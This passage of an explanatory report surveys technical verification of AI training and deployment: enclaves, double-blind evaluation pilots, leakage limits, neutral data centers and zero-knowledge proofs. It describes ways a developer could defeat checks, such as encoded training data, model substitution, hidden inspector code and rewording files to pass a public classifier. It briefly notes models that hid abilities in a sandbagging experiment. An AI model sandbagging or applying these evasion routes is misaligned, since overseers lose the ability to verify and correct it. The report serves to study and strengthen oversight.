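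Lucid Computing's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* also summarizes a progress report by Amodo. Recomputation algorithms have advanced considerably, but Amodo rates several other areas of work as "not on track": securing the computers that do the re-runs, making sure that taps are correctly installed, and physical security and audits. Attempts to defeat recomputation have not started. These grades are probably credible, because they are unflattering and come from a company that hopes to sell verification hardware.

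### Hidden computers and misleading data

Taps observe only the clusters that have them. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026), a tap design from Oxford, explicitly excludes undeclared computers. Governments would have to find those by other means, such as chip sales records, electricity use, satellite images and whistleblowers. The IAEA's accounting missed Iraq's secret nuclear programme because it, too, covered only what had been declared.

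Even a perfect re-run shows only that training on the recorded data turned one set of recorded weights into the next. The data may still not be what the developer says they are. A folder labelled "chemistry textbooks" could contain banned biological sequences written in a simple code, and every segment would still reproduce exactly. A developer could also train a secret model on banned data elsewhere and have it write harmless-looking training texts for the declared one. The inspector would have to examine the data as well, with search software or another AI model, and could still miss a good disguise.

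A hash reveals almost nothing, but re-running a segment puts trade secrets at risk because the verifier needs the code, the data for that segment and the full set of weights at its start. Checking fewer segments does little to reduce this risk, because a single checkpoint from late in training is almost the finished product. Choi and colleagues assume that the verifier will keep the material safe, though they suggest that future versions could use an isolated cluster that both sides trust. A government would be unlikely to accept that assumption if the verifier was a rival power. The re-run would have to take place on computers from which neither side could remove the other's secrets, unless the developer could replace the re-run with a mathematical proof that the inspector can check without seeing the data.

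## Running the inspector's tests inside protected hardware

Some processors can already run a program on data that the machine's owner cannot read. Engineers call this confidential computing, and the protected part of the machine an enclave. Cloud companies offer enclaves to customers who do not want to trust them with their data. A developer and an inspector could use one to test a model, or to re-run part of its training, without the inspector seeing the weights or the developer seeing the test.

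### Enclaves and attestation

A chip maker burns secret numbers into each chip, and the chip derives a private key from them for signing messages. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) explains that the maker also publishes certificates for the matching public keys, so anyone can check that a signature came from a genuine chip. The chip encrypts the enclave's memory with a separate key, which it creates when the enclave starts and destroys when the enclave stops. A cloud company that reads this memory from outside finds only scrambled data.

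Encryption alone would not keep the inspector's test questions secret from the developer, because the program inside the enclave might pass them on. The inspector also needs attestation, which is a statement, signed by the chip, of which code it is running and in what state. As the machine starts up, each layer of software hashes the next before handing over control, starting with the firmware and ending with the test program. The chip signs the hashes, and the inspector compares them with those of the software that both sides approved.

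A developer might save an honest statement from March and present it again in September, after changing the software. To prevent this, the inspector sends a new random number each time, which the chip has to include in the statement. The statement also contains a public key that the enclave created at startup. The inspector encrypts the questions with this key so that only this enclave can read them, which prevents the developer from diverting them to another machine.

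A matching hash shows only that the enclave is running a particular file. To find out what the file does, somebody has to read the source code, build it and get the same hash, which Huawei's British examiners struggled to do for years. If the builds are reproducible, one honest outsider who gets a different hash is enough to expose a substitution, so not every user has to check.

Once both sides trust the software, they can combine their secrets. In a textbook example, two millionaires want to know who is richer without revealing their wealth. Each sends their net worth to an enclave, which outputs who is richer, deletes both figures and shuts down.

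### Secrets on both sides

An inspector may have as much to hide as a developer. Harack (2026) points out in *AI Verification* that a test of what a model knows about biological weapons may itself contain dangerous knowledge. Test questions also lose their value if they reach the developer beforehand, which can happen by accident. Trask and colleagues cite research that found strong evidence that about half of 31 models had been trained on leaked test questions. An inspector who tests a model through the developer's ordinary interface reveals every question to the developer, and developers will rarely hand over a copy of the weights.

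Mutual privacy means that a test protects both the model and the questions. Such a test goes roughly like this:

1. One side starts the enclave, usually on a rented machine in a cloud company's data center. It can switch the enclave off but has no other privileges.
2. Both sides request the chip's statement and check it.
3. If necessary, the developer uploads a fake model and the inspector uploads fake questions, so that each can write code that works with the other's files.
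4. Each side uploads its code, and both read and approve what will run.
5. The developer sends the encrypted weights, and the inspector sends the encrypted questions.
6. The enclave runs the test, sends the agreed result to the agreed recipients and shuts down.

The approval step is difficult because the code may also contain trade secrets. A developer may want to hide how its model works, and an inspector how it scores the answers. Trask and colleagues propose letting each side hide parts of its code, provided the hidden parts use only functions from an approved list. These functions are elementary, such as adding two tables of numbers, and none can send data out of the enclave. The inspector then knows that the hidden code cannot leak the questions, but does not learn how the developer combined the functions.

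### Pilots from 2024 to 2026

In 2024 OpenMined, the UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic tried this on an Nvidia H100 chip in Microsoft's cloud. They used GPT-2, a small public model, in place of Anthropic's own models, and five rows of CAMEL-bio, a public biology dataset, in place of the institute's confidential tests.

Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues report in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* that the whole process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds with everyone on the same call. Moving the files, running the model and returning the result took 1 minute and 11 seconds of that, about 4 percent. The participants spent the rest agreeing on what to run. Some wanted a simple sign that the enclave was secure, like the lock icon in a web browser, because the technical details were hard to follow.

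The 2024 pilot showed that two organizations could approve a computation together and run it without exchanging files. It did not test whether the enclave could withstand an attack, and it did not hide the model's architecture. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* acknowledges that the pilot missed the central goal of protecting two organizations' real secrets. Harack wrote in April 2026 that the approach "could be applied at scale today". That seems too optimistic, since the pilot used a single chip and its organizers said they still had to study larger clusters.

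*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) describes a Cambridge prototype that checks whether the model customers use is the one that was tested. The enclave that runs the test publishes a signed record linking the result to hashes of the model and the test. When a customer later uses the model, an enclave checks that the weights it has loaded match the record, and stops if they do not. This would catch a developer that passes the test with one model and sells another, but not one that runs a different model outside any enclave for its own research.

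The Cambridge prototype ran a compressed model with 8 billion weights at fewer than two tokens a second, compared with 202 for the uncompressed model on an unprotected AI chip. In the prototype, 100,000 tokens cost $5.80 instead of $0.12. Much of the difference arose because the prototype used a type of enclave that works only with general-purpose processors. According to Nvidia's figures, AI chips such as the H100 lose less than 5 percent of their speed when they run an enclave.

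In August 2026 Google DeepMind announced the first pilot with real secrets on both sides. The pilot used Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, one of Google's smaller proprietary models, on a single H100 in Google's cloud. AVERI, a research institute for AI auditing, tested the model with questions that MLCommons, a benchmark organization, had kept in reserve and never shown to any model. The questions covered subjects such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm. Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran a second test with its own questions about content that would be harmful in Singapore. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) reports that the evaluators could not see the model's weights and Google could not see the questions.

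The evaluators had to trust Google for the second half of that claim. In their report on the pilot, Trask and colleagues, several of whom work for Google, are open about the reasons:

- The evaluators could not inspect all the code, because it would have taken Google too much work to replace its proprietary components with public ones. AVERI knew this and accepted it.
- Outsiders could not rebuild the enclave's operating system and get the same hash, because each build includes private signing keys.
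- Google's own service signed and checked the attestation.

Google, the company under test, therefore also owned the machine, supplied code that nobody else had read and vouched for the enclave. This arrangement is probably enough to keep test questions from accidentally entering its training data, the main purpose of the pilot. An inspector who suspected Google of cheating would need stronger evidence.

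By April 2026, the AI center at NIST, the US standards agency, had signed a research agreement with OpenMined to use its software for evaluations, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST’s CAISI Collaborates With OpenMined to Develop Privacy-Preserving Methods for AI Evaluations*. NIST wants to develop voluntary standards from what it learns.

All these pilots gave a model questions and collected its answers, which an evaluator with black-box access can also do. An enclave could also run an inspector's code directly on the weights, or train the model further. In the British sandbagging experiment, further training brought back abilities that models had been hiding, and in an enclave an inspector could do the same training without holding the weights. A pilot of this kind would show more about how useful enclaves are for inspections than another set of questions would.

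### A leakage budget

The enclave protects the developer only if the result that leaves it is small. A result with n possible values can reveal at most log₂ n bits, so the two sides can work out in advance how much any test could leak.

| What leaves the enclave | Most it can reveal |
|---|---|
| Pass or fail | 1 bit |
| The number of correct answers out of 1,000 | About 10 bits |
| 1,000 separate yes-or-no answers | 1,000 bits |
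| 1,000 written answers of 300 words each | About 14 million bits |
| A weight file of 810 gigabytes | About 6.5 trillion bits |

The weights are fairly safe, as they are when scores leave a secure room. At 1,000 bits per test, a dishonest inspector would need about 6.5 billion tests to get the whole weights file. Even the model's written answers contain far too little information to reconstruct it. AVERI received these answers in the Google pilot because its staff judged them, but Google's customers get the same kind of text every day.

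Design choices are much harder to protect. Suppose a developer's secret is the share of its training data that other AI models generated. An inspector could ask whether the share is more than 50 percent, then, depending on the answer, whether it is more than 25 or 75 percent, and keep halving the range. Seven answers would give the share to the nearest percent. Twenty well-chosen yes-or-no questions can pick out one option from a million, and the answers could save a rival months of experiments.

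So the developer also has to check what each answer means. If the developer can read the inspector's code, it can refuse a question about its training data in a test that is supposed to be about nerve agents. But mutual privacy lets the inspector hide part of that code. The approved list of functions stops the hidden part from sending files out, but the hidden part could still output "yes" when the model has more than 100 layers instead of when the model gives a dangerous answer. This risk is small if the code can only query the model, and much larger if it can read the weights or training records, which are what an inspector most needs to examine.

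Reporting only the total score would help, since it cuts the information the results could reveal from 1,000 bits to about 10. The Oxford Martin School's 2025 report, by Ben Harack and colleagues, suggests that each side could also run automated checks on the other's hidden code and, if necessary, call in a human assessor.

### Whom each side has to trust

An enclave is only as trustworthy as the company that made the chip. If a chip's secret numbers leak, or the maker mishandles the keys it uses to certify its chips, someone could forge a statement that an unprotected machine is secure. The maker also keeps the lowest layers of the chip's software secret, so outsiders cannot rebuild them. Trask and colleagues note that every customer gets the same version of these layers, which makes it hard to use them against a particular victim.

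The cloud company and the chip maker would normally have to work together to cheat a customer. A British institute testing an American model may reasonably consider that unlikely. A Chinese inspector would have more reason to worry, because the pilots with AI chips used processors from Intel, AMD and Nvidia. All three companies are American, and the US government might be able to make them cooperate.

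Current enclaves also offer only limited protection against a skilled attacker who physically possesses the machine, according to *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), a report on a meeting of more than 100 researchers and engineers.

The largest models pose a separate problem because they don't fit on one chip. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so it would take at least 11 of them to hold an 810-gigabyte weight file, and the connections between them would need protection too. Nvidia has advertised newer chips that it says can provide this protection across large clusters with little loss of speed. But in May 2026 the *AViD Workshop 2026* report still described current systems as typically unsuitable for leading models, whose weights take up several terabytes. Larger clusters may also leak more, because the way the chips communicate could reveal something about the model.

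Harack thinks that confidential computing is probably good enough for commercial models but not for state secrets, because its designers did not intend it to resist the United States or China. The distinction is sensible, but the weights of a leading model may be both a commercial secret and a state secret. A rival government has much stronger reasons to steal them than an ordinary competitor does, and far more resources.

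### A neutral data center for rival states

For rival states, the Oxford Martin School proposes a neutral data center that both sides oversee. The developer would keep training and running its models in its own data center, where hardware that both governments have inspected would produce commitments to the code, data and weights. The developer would later send the encrypted records to the neutral center, where computers would check them against the commitments so that the developer could not substitute harmless records. The inspecting government's secret tests would then run on the real files inside enclaves. Only the results would leave, and the computers would delete everything else.

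The two governments would build and maintain the center together, preferably in a country not closely aligned with either. That country or an international institution could run it, but in normal operation nothing would enter or leave unless both governments agreed. Their inspectors would examine the hardware before use, and cameras and other sensors would monitor it afterwards. Because the host could still seize the building by force, each government might insist on the right to wipe or destroy every device that holds data, without asking the other.

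A developer that was cheating could also use this right to wipe the machines just before they produced an unfavorable result. The agreement would have to require the developer to supply the same records again and treat a refusal as a sign of a violation. The commitments make this practical, because the developer could not alter the records between the two attempts.

Supplying the chips may be the hardest part, because both sides would have to trust them. Nobody knows how to examine a leading AI chip completely without destroying it, and even a government that took dozens of chips apart could not be sure that the others were the same. The two governments could supervise production together, but that would expose the trade secrets of companies such as Nvidia and TSMC, which manufactures chips for many designers, so the chip industry would object instead of the AI developers.

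Scher and Thiergart warn that it could take years of joint work before both sides trusted such a center. They also think that several layers of ordinary security might be enough even if nobody can vouch for the chips. Those layers could plausibly prevent theft, because a rigged chip in a sealed building has few ways to pass on what it has copied, but the chip could still falsify a result. Running the same test on different makers' chips would make a false result easier to notice, but any one broken enclave could then leak the secrets, a risk that Schnabl and colleagues point out in their own design.

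Some questions may need human judgment, for example if an automated test gives an unclear result. Human assessors, like visitors to a secure room, would remember what they read. A report from the Oxford Martin School suggests that they could give a single yes or no for each judgment, perhaps by using a flag visible to both sides from outside the building. Afterwards they might be barred for several years from working for any government or major AI company. In an extreme case they might have to live in isolation for years, which the report considers unworkable in most situations.

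No such center exists yet. The Oxford Martin School thinks construction could start immediately, but acknowledges that there is no publicly known robust solution to the main security problems. When it wrote its 2025 report, it knew of no civilian AI data center that experts believed could withstand a serious attack by a capable state. Inspectors would also need reliable software for testing training data and code, and that software is at an early stage. The scheme could not by itself verify computations in which a model used the internet, as many AI agents do, because the model could exchange data with computers outside the inspected system.

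Designers of other parts of the system often assume that the testing center will exist. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to record a data center's traffic without a chip that both sides trust. But it does not cover the facility that would later open and test those records, where the chips would have to handle the actual secrets.

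A domestic regulator would have an easier task, because it and the developers can usually buy the same chips and take disputes to the same courts. The Oxford Martin School suggests that a regulator could build its own version of the center and let industry and civil society groups verify that it cannot take companies' data.

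## Zero-knowledge proofs, from warheads to training runs

An enclave requires both sides to trust the company that made the chip. A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true and reveals nothing else. The inspector can check it on any computer, without trusting the developer's chips. Physicists have built a version that uses bubbles in gel and needs no algebra.

### Comparing warheads without recording the secret

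In *A New Approach to Nuclear Warhead Verification Using a Zero-Knowledge Protocol*, Glaser, Barak and Goldston proposed a way to compare warheads that avoids the complexity of information barriers. In *A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification* (2014), they worked out a version in which nobody records the secret.

Suppose the inspector has picked a warhead that is almost certainly real because it came from a deployed missile, and wants to know whether a second item is the same. Each item stands between a source of fast neutrons and a grid of gel-filled detectors. A neutron that hits a droplet in the gel leaves a visible bubble.

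Before the inspection, the host secretly puts some bubbles into each detector:

preloaded bubbles = N − bubbles expected behind a real warhead.

N is the same for every detector, and the scientists used 5,000 in their simulations. If a real warhead would let through enough neutrons to make 1,800 bubbles in one detector, the host preloads 3,200. After the measurement, that detector and all the others contain about 5,000 bubbles each, so the image is flat. If the item is a fake that lets through enough neutrons for 2,300 bubbles, the total is 5,500. Chance alone moves a count of 5,000 by about √5,000, or 71, so the extra 500 are easy to see. The host also has to vary the preloads randomly, because otherwise the size of the random variation in the totals would reveal how many neutrons came through.

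The host could cheat by preloading the detectors to suit the fake warhead. To prevent this, the host supplies two sets of detectors and the inspector decides which set goes behind which item. If one set suits the real warhead and the other suits the fake, the inspector has a 50 percent chance of mismatching them and exposing the difference. A cheating host has a one in 32 chance of going undetected through five such rounds, after which Glaser and Goldston (2015) put the inspector's confidence at 95 percent.

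The host also takes a risk, because if a real warhead is slightly misaligned, the image is no longer flat and the inspector may see part of its outline.

Sébastien Philippe and colleagues tested the method at Princeton with steel and aluminium cubes instead of warheads. *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification* (2016) reports that their detectors could confirm that two objects were identical without revealing their shape or composition. But fast neutrons are poor at distinguishing isotopes of the same metal, which a cheat could exploit. *Physical cryptographic verification of nuclear warheads* (2016), from MIT, proposed a method that identifies isotopes as well as shape and scrambles the result physically, without electronics or software. In *Experimental demonstration of an isotope-sensitive warhead verification technique using nuclear resonance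 fluorescence* (2017), MIT researchers tested part of this method on stand-ins for warheads and could tell the "genuine" ones from the fakes.

### Completeness, soundness and zero knowledge

The physicists borrowed the idea from computer science. According to Philippe, Barak and Glaser (2015), Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff introduced zero-knowledge proofs in the 1980s. Such a proof needs three properties, and the warhead comparison has all three in some form.

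- **Completeness:** if the statement is true and both sides follow the rules, the inspector accepts it. A real warhead gives a flat image.
- **Soundness:** if the statement is false, a cheat has almost no chance of getting it accepted. With the bubble detectors, the chance is one in 32 after five rounds and about one in a million after twenty.
- **Zero knowledge:** the inspector learns only that the statement is true. Cryptographers test this by asking whether the inspector could have produced everything they saw without the other side's help. Anyone can put about 5,000 bubbles into every detector without going near a warhead, so a flat image can't contain a secret.

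For an AI model, the statement to be proved might be that the weights matching a commitment gave a particular answer to a particular question, or that committed data and code produced particular weights. The developer writes the computation as a long list of equations and proves that it knows numbers that satisfy all of them. Many of these proofs are short and quick to check, so an inspector doesn't need a data center.

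### Checking a multiplication without repeating it

AI models spend most of their time multiplying matrices, which are tables of numbers. An old method called Freivalds' algorithm lets someone check this work much faster than doing it. Suppose a developer multiplies matrix A, with rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), by matrix B, with rows (5, 6) and (7, 8), and reports the result as matrix C, with rows (19, 22) and (43, 50).

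The inspector picks two random numbers, say r = (1, 2), and calculates

B × r = (17, 23), then A × (17, 23) = (63, 143),

and separately

C × r = (63, 143).

The results match. If the developer had changed the 50 in C to 51, the last calculation would have given (63, 145). In practice, both sides calculate with remainders after division by a large prime p, and a wrong C has at most a 1/p chance of passing. One recent system uses a prime of about two billion. For matrices with 16,384 rows and columns, the check takes about 5,500 times fewer multiplications than computing the product.

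This simple version still shows the inspector all three matrices. Proof systems apply related checks to matrices that the developer has committed to but not revealed, and add random numbers to mask what the inspector sees. For steps that are awkward to write as equations, the developer proves that each input-output pair appears in a public table.

A proof takes little computation to check but is slow to make. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) explains that AI chips are built for fast, approximate arithmetic, while proofs need exact arithmetic, often with much larger numbers. The developer also has to commit to many of the intermediate results, which take up far more space than the model. Proving one small training step for a model with 7 billion weights uses about 2.9 terabytes of chip memory in total, and the work fits on one chip only because the software processes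 one layer at a time.

### Measured systems

An early system needed about an hour to prove a single run of GPT-2. By 2024, zkLLM could do the same for a model with 13 billion weights in under 15 minutes. The fastest results came in November 2026 from Anthropic's FlashProve and from *Sable* (Solberg, 2026). Each system in this table used a single chip, but the chip types differed, so the times are only roughly comparable.

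| System | What it proves | Model size | Proving time |
|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | One pass through 2,048 tokens of text | 13 billion weights | 803 seconds |
| Sable | A whole exchange of 4,096 tokens | 32 billion | 92.5 seconds |
| FlashProve | The next token after a text of up to 1,024 tokens | 401 billion, of which each token uses 16 billion | About 9 seconds per text, in batches of 24 |
| VeriLoRA | One fine-tuning step | 13 billion | 249 seconds |
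| zkLLMPoT | A model's score on a 512-token test | 13 billion | 131 seconds for the operations measured |

Sable takes 41 to 50 times as long to prove an exchange as to compute it. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) puts FlashProve's overhead at 71 to 93 times the ordinary processing of a prompt. Proving every answer from a busy chatbot would therefore take too much computation, but proving one in a thousand would add only about 4 to 9 percent to the computing bill. The developer would have to commit to all its answers before the inspector chose which to check.

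Sable gains speed by giving up zero knowledge. Solberg calculates that about 19,000 of its proofs would reveal the model's weights, so it is suitable only for models whose weights are already public. FlashProve hides the weights. Its designers proved the protocol's soundness and zero knowledge in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, but they only tested the programs that implement it, so a bug could still let a false proof through.

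Both systems also replace the model's usual arithmetic with whole-number arithmetic, which changes some answers. Sable's most likely next token matches the original model's in 86.3 percent of positions, and FlashProve's in roughly 91 to 93 percent. A developer that wanted to prove what its customers received would have to serve them the whole-number version. Solberg wrote software to serve it that runs about as fast as a model in a common compressed format when handling one request at a time, but slower when handling many at once.

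Song's FlashProve-Next instead checks random samples of the calculations the chips performed, allowing for rounding. With its default settings, a provider could skip just under half of the computing work and still pass. Song chose this limit to catch providers that substitute a cheaper model, since most of the calculations would then be wrong. An inspector looking for subtler cheating would need stricter settings, which require more computation.

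Other researchers have reduced the computation further by accepting weaker guarantees. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) proves the computations in randomly chosen layers of models with up to 70 billion weights, but according to Song its prototype is not zero-knowledge. In *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026), committing to a model's intermediate results takes 5.8 milliseconds, compared with 388 seconds for a zkLLM proof with the same 7-billion-weight model. But each check reveals some of the weights to the verifier, and the method's security depends on how models behave as well as on cryptography.

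Anthropic suggests that proofs like FlashProve's could help verify limits on the pace of AI development. They work well for showing which model wrote a particular reply. But they cover only the replies a developer proves, not anything else its data center is running.

### Proofs about training

Training is harder to prove than answering a question, because each step also works backward through the model to compute how every weight should change. VeriLoRA, the best-known attempt with large models, proves a limited kind of fine-tuning in which most weights stay fixed and only a small add-on changes. Even so, a proof takes about a thousand times as long as the step. Proving 100,000 steps at 250 seconds each would take 290 days on one chip. A real training run also changes all the weights and processes far more text in each step.

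*zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) avoids the problem by proving a fact about the finished model. The developer commits to the weights before the auditor chooses the test questions, so it can't train the model to pass. It then proves the model's score without revealing the weights. However, the developer sees the questions, so the auditor can't reuse them or ask dangerous ones. Although "PoT" stands for "proof of training", the method proves nothing about what data the developer used.

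### The June 2026 proposal

Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, published in June 2026, want to prove facts about the training run itself. Their plan combines zero-knowledge proofs with commitments, network taps and random checks:

1. Before training, the developer commits to its data, its starting weights and a precise description of a training step. The description stays secret.
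2. The auditor picks some of the data at random. The developer runs one training step on them and proves that it followed the description.
3. During the run, the chips hash six sets of intermediate results per layer at every step. Taps on the cables between machines hash the traffic independently.
4. The auditor signs the chain of hashes, so the developer can't change it, and only then reveals which steps and values to check.
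5. The developer repeats the chosen calculations from saved weights. It then produces a proof, about 200 kilobytes long, that the results match both the commitments and the traffic.

Unlike in an ordinary re-run, the inspector never receives the weights. The developer also keeps the data and code private, though the inspector can work out how many layers the model has.

The proof also checks the chips' real arithmetic, including its rounding. It recalculates a random sample of entries in each matrix, which takes about 90 equations for every multiplication and addition. Freivalds' trick wouldn't work because it adds numbers in a different order from the chip, so it would reject correct results that differ only by rounding. With a sample of 4,605 entries, the chance of missing a false result is about one in 10²⁰ if 1 percent of the entries are wrong, but 1 percent if 0.1 percent are wrong,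 and 63 percent if 0.01 percent are.

The method is best at enforcing a limit on computation. Each proof updates a running total and shows that the total is still below the limit. A developer that secretly used a wider model would be caught when it had to open a commitment to weights of the declared shape. If it trained on twice as much data as declared, half of its steps would use undeclared data, and seven random checks would have a 99 percent chance of catching it. The taps would detect extra training steps. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that checks of this kind would cost $15,000 to $25,000 for a $100 million training run.

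### From 500,000-fold to 10 percent

In 2025 Mauricio Baker and colleagues reported an estimate that zero-knowledge proofs would make training about 500,000 times as expensive. At that rate, a $100 million run would cost $50 trillion. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that their plan would add 2 to 10 percent to the cost, or $2 million to $10 million for the same run.

The two figures differ mainly because they cover different amounts of proving. The older one is for methods that prove every operation. By Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues' figures, proving every multiplication in a single training step of a model the size of Llama 3.1, with 405 billion weights, would take 1,024 chips more than 170 years. Sampling the entries cuts this to about seven hours and $14,000. That is still far too slow for all 100,000 steps of a run, so their budget includes only ten full-step checks, along with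 10,000 checks of single operations and a few hundred of intermediate size. Together, these proofs cost about $326,000, or 0.33 percent of the training budget.

Most of the 2 to 10 percent has little to do with cryptography. The largest part, 1.6 to 8.2 percent, comes from making the chips add numbers in a fixed order so that re-runs match exactly. Hashing the intermediate results adds another 0.5 to 1.5 percent.

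Sampling takes fewer resources than proving every operation, but it gives a weaker guarantee because it can miss small amounts of cheating. The new plan also depends on trustworthy network taps, which a purely mathematical proof would not need. This trade-off is reasonable for a limit on computation, because a developer has to do a lot of extra training to gain anything.

### What has not been measured

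Nearly all of these overhead figures are estimates. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues measured the overhead of adding numbers in a fixed order, which grew with longer texts, but they used a 7-billion-weight model on eight chips. Very large models are often also split across chips in a way that requires constant communication inside each machine. The settings that make this communication repeatable reduced its speed by 64 to 89 percent, and the taps can't detect it. The proposal relies on new software to fix the slowdown and leaves the detection problem unsolved.

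The plan doesn't yet cover mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their weights for each token. Which weights they use depends on the text, so the developer can't specify the whole computation in advance. The plan also doesn't cover reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from text it has written. That text depends on random numbers, and Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues suggest that developers could commit to these numbers so that a re-run would produce the same text. Many leading models use both methods, so for now the plan can verify only part of how they are made. It doesn't cover training spread over several data centers either.

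Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues list 13 open problems and expect a deployable prototype within about 36 months, by about mid-2029. The riskiest problem is proving the backward pass of training in the chips' real arithmetic. Nobody had done this for a complete language model, and the first goal is to do it for a model with only a million weights. If that turns out to be impossible, the plan would need a new design.

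Recent speed gains make the schedule more believable than it would have been in 2024. Sable is 40 to 64 times faster than zkLLM per weight and token, although part of that comes from a better chip. But Sable and FlashProve prove whole-number versions of finished models and don't address the backward pass. Even if the cryptography is ready by 2029, somebody still has to install taps in data centers and match the traffic on the cables to the numbers in the model.

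### Writing a rule that a computer can check

A proof system needs an exact statement, and laws are seldom written that precisely. "The run used fewer than 10²⁵ operations" is fairly easy to translate into a form a computer can check, once both sides have agreed on how to count operations. "The deployed weights are the tested weights" is even easier. But a computer cannot evaluate "the developer used no dangerous data", because people have to decide what counts as dangerous.

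Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues replace such a rule with one about a classifier, a program that sorts documents into categories. The developer would prove that a public classifier flags less than a certain share of the developer's training data. This statement is exact, but it differs from the original rule because the classifier will miss some dangerous documents and flag some harmless ones. Because the classifier is public, a developer can also test files against it and reword them until they pass.

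Random sampling can also miss rare dangerous documents. If the auditor checks 4,600 random documents and the classifier flags none, the auditor can be 99 percent confident that it would flag less than 0.1 percent of the whole dataset. In a dataset of a billion documents, that could still mean almost a million dangerous ones, and a few hundred might be enough to give a model information it should not have. The developer could run the classifier on every document instead, but proving this would take much more computation, and any dangerous document the classifier missed would still get through.

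Chemical weapons inspectors also rely on a list, which governments negotiated and can amend. An AI agreement would need people with similar authority to choose the classifier, set the threshold and change both when developers find a way around them.
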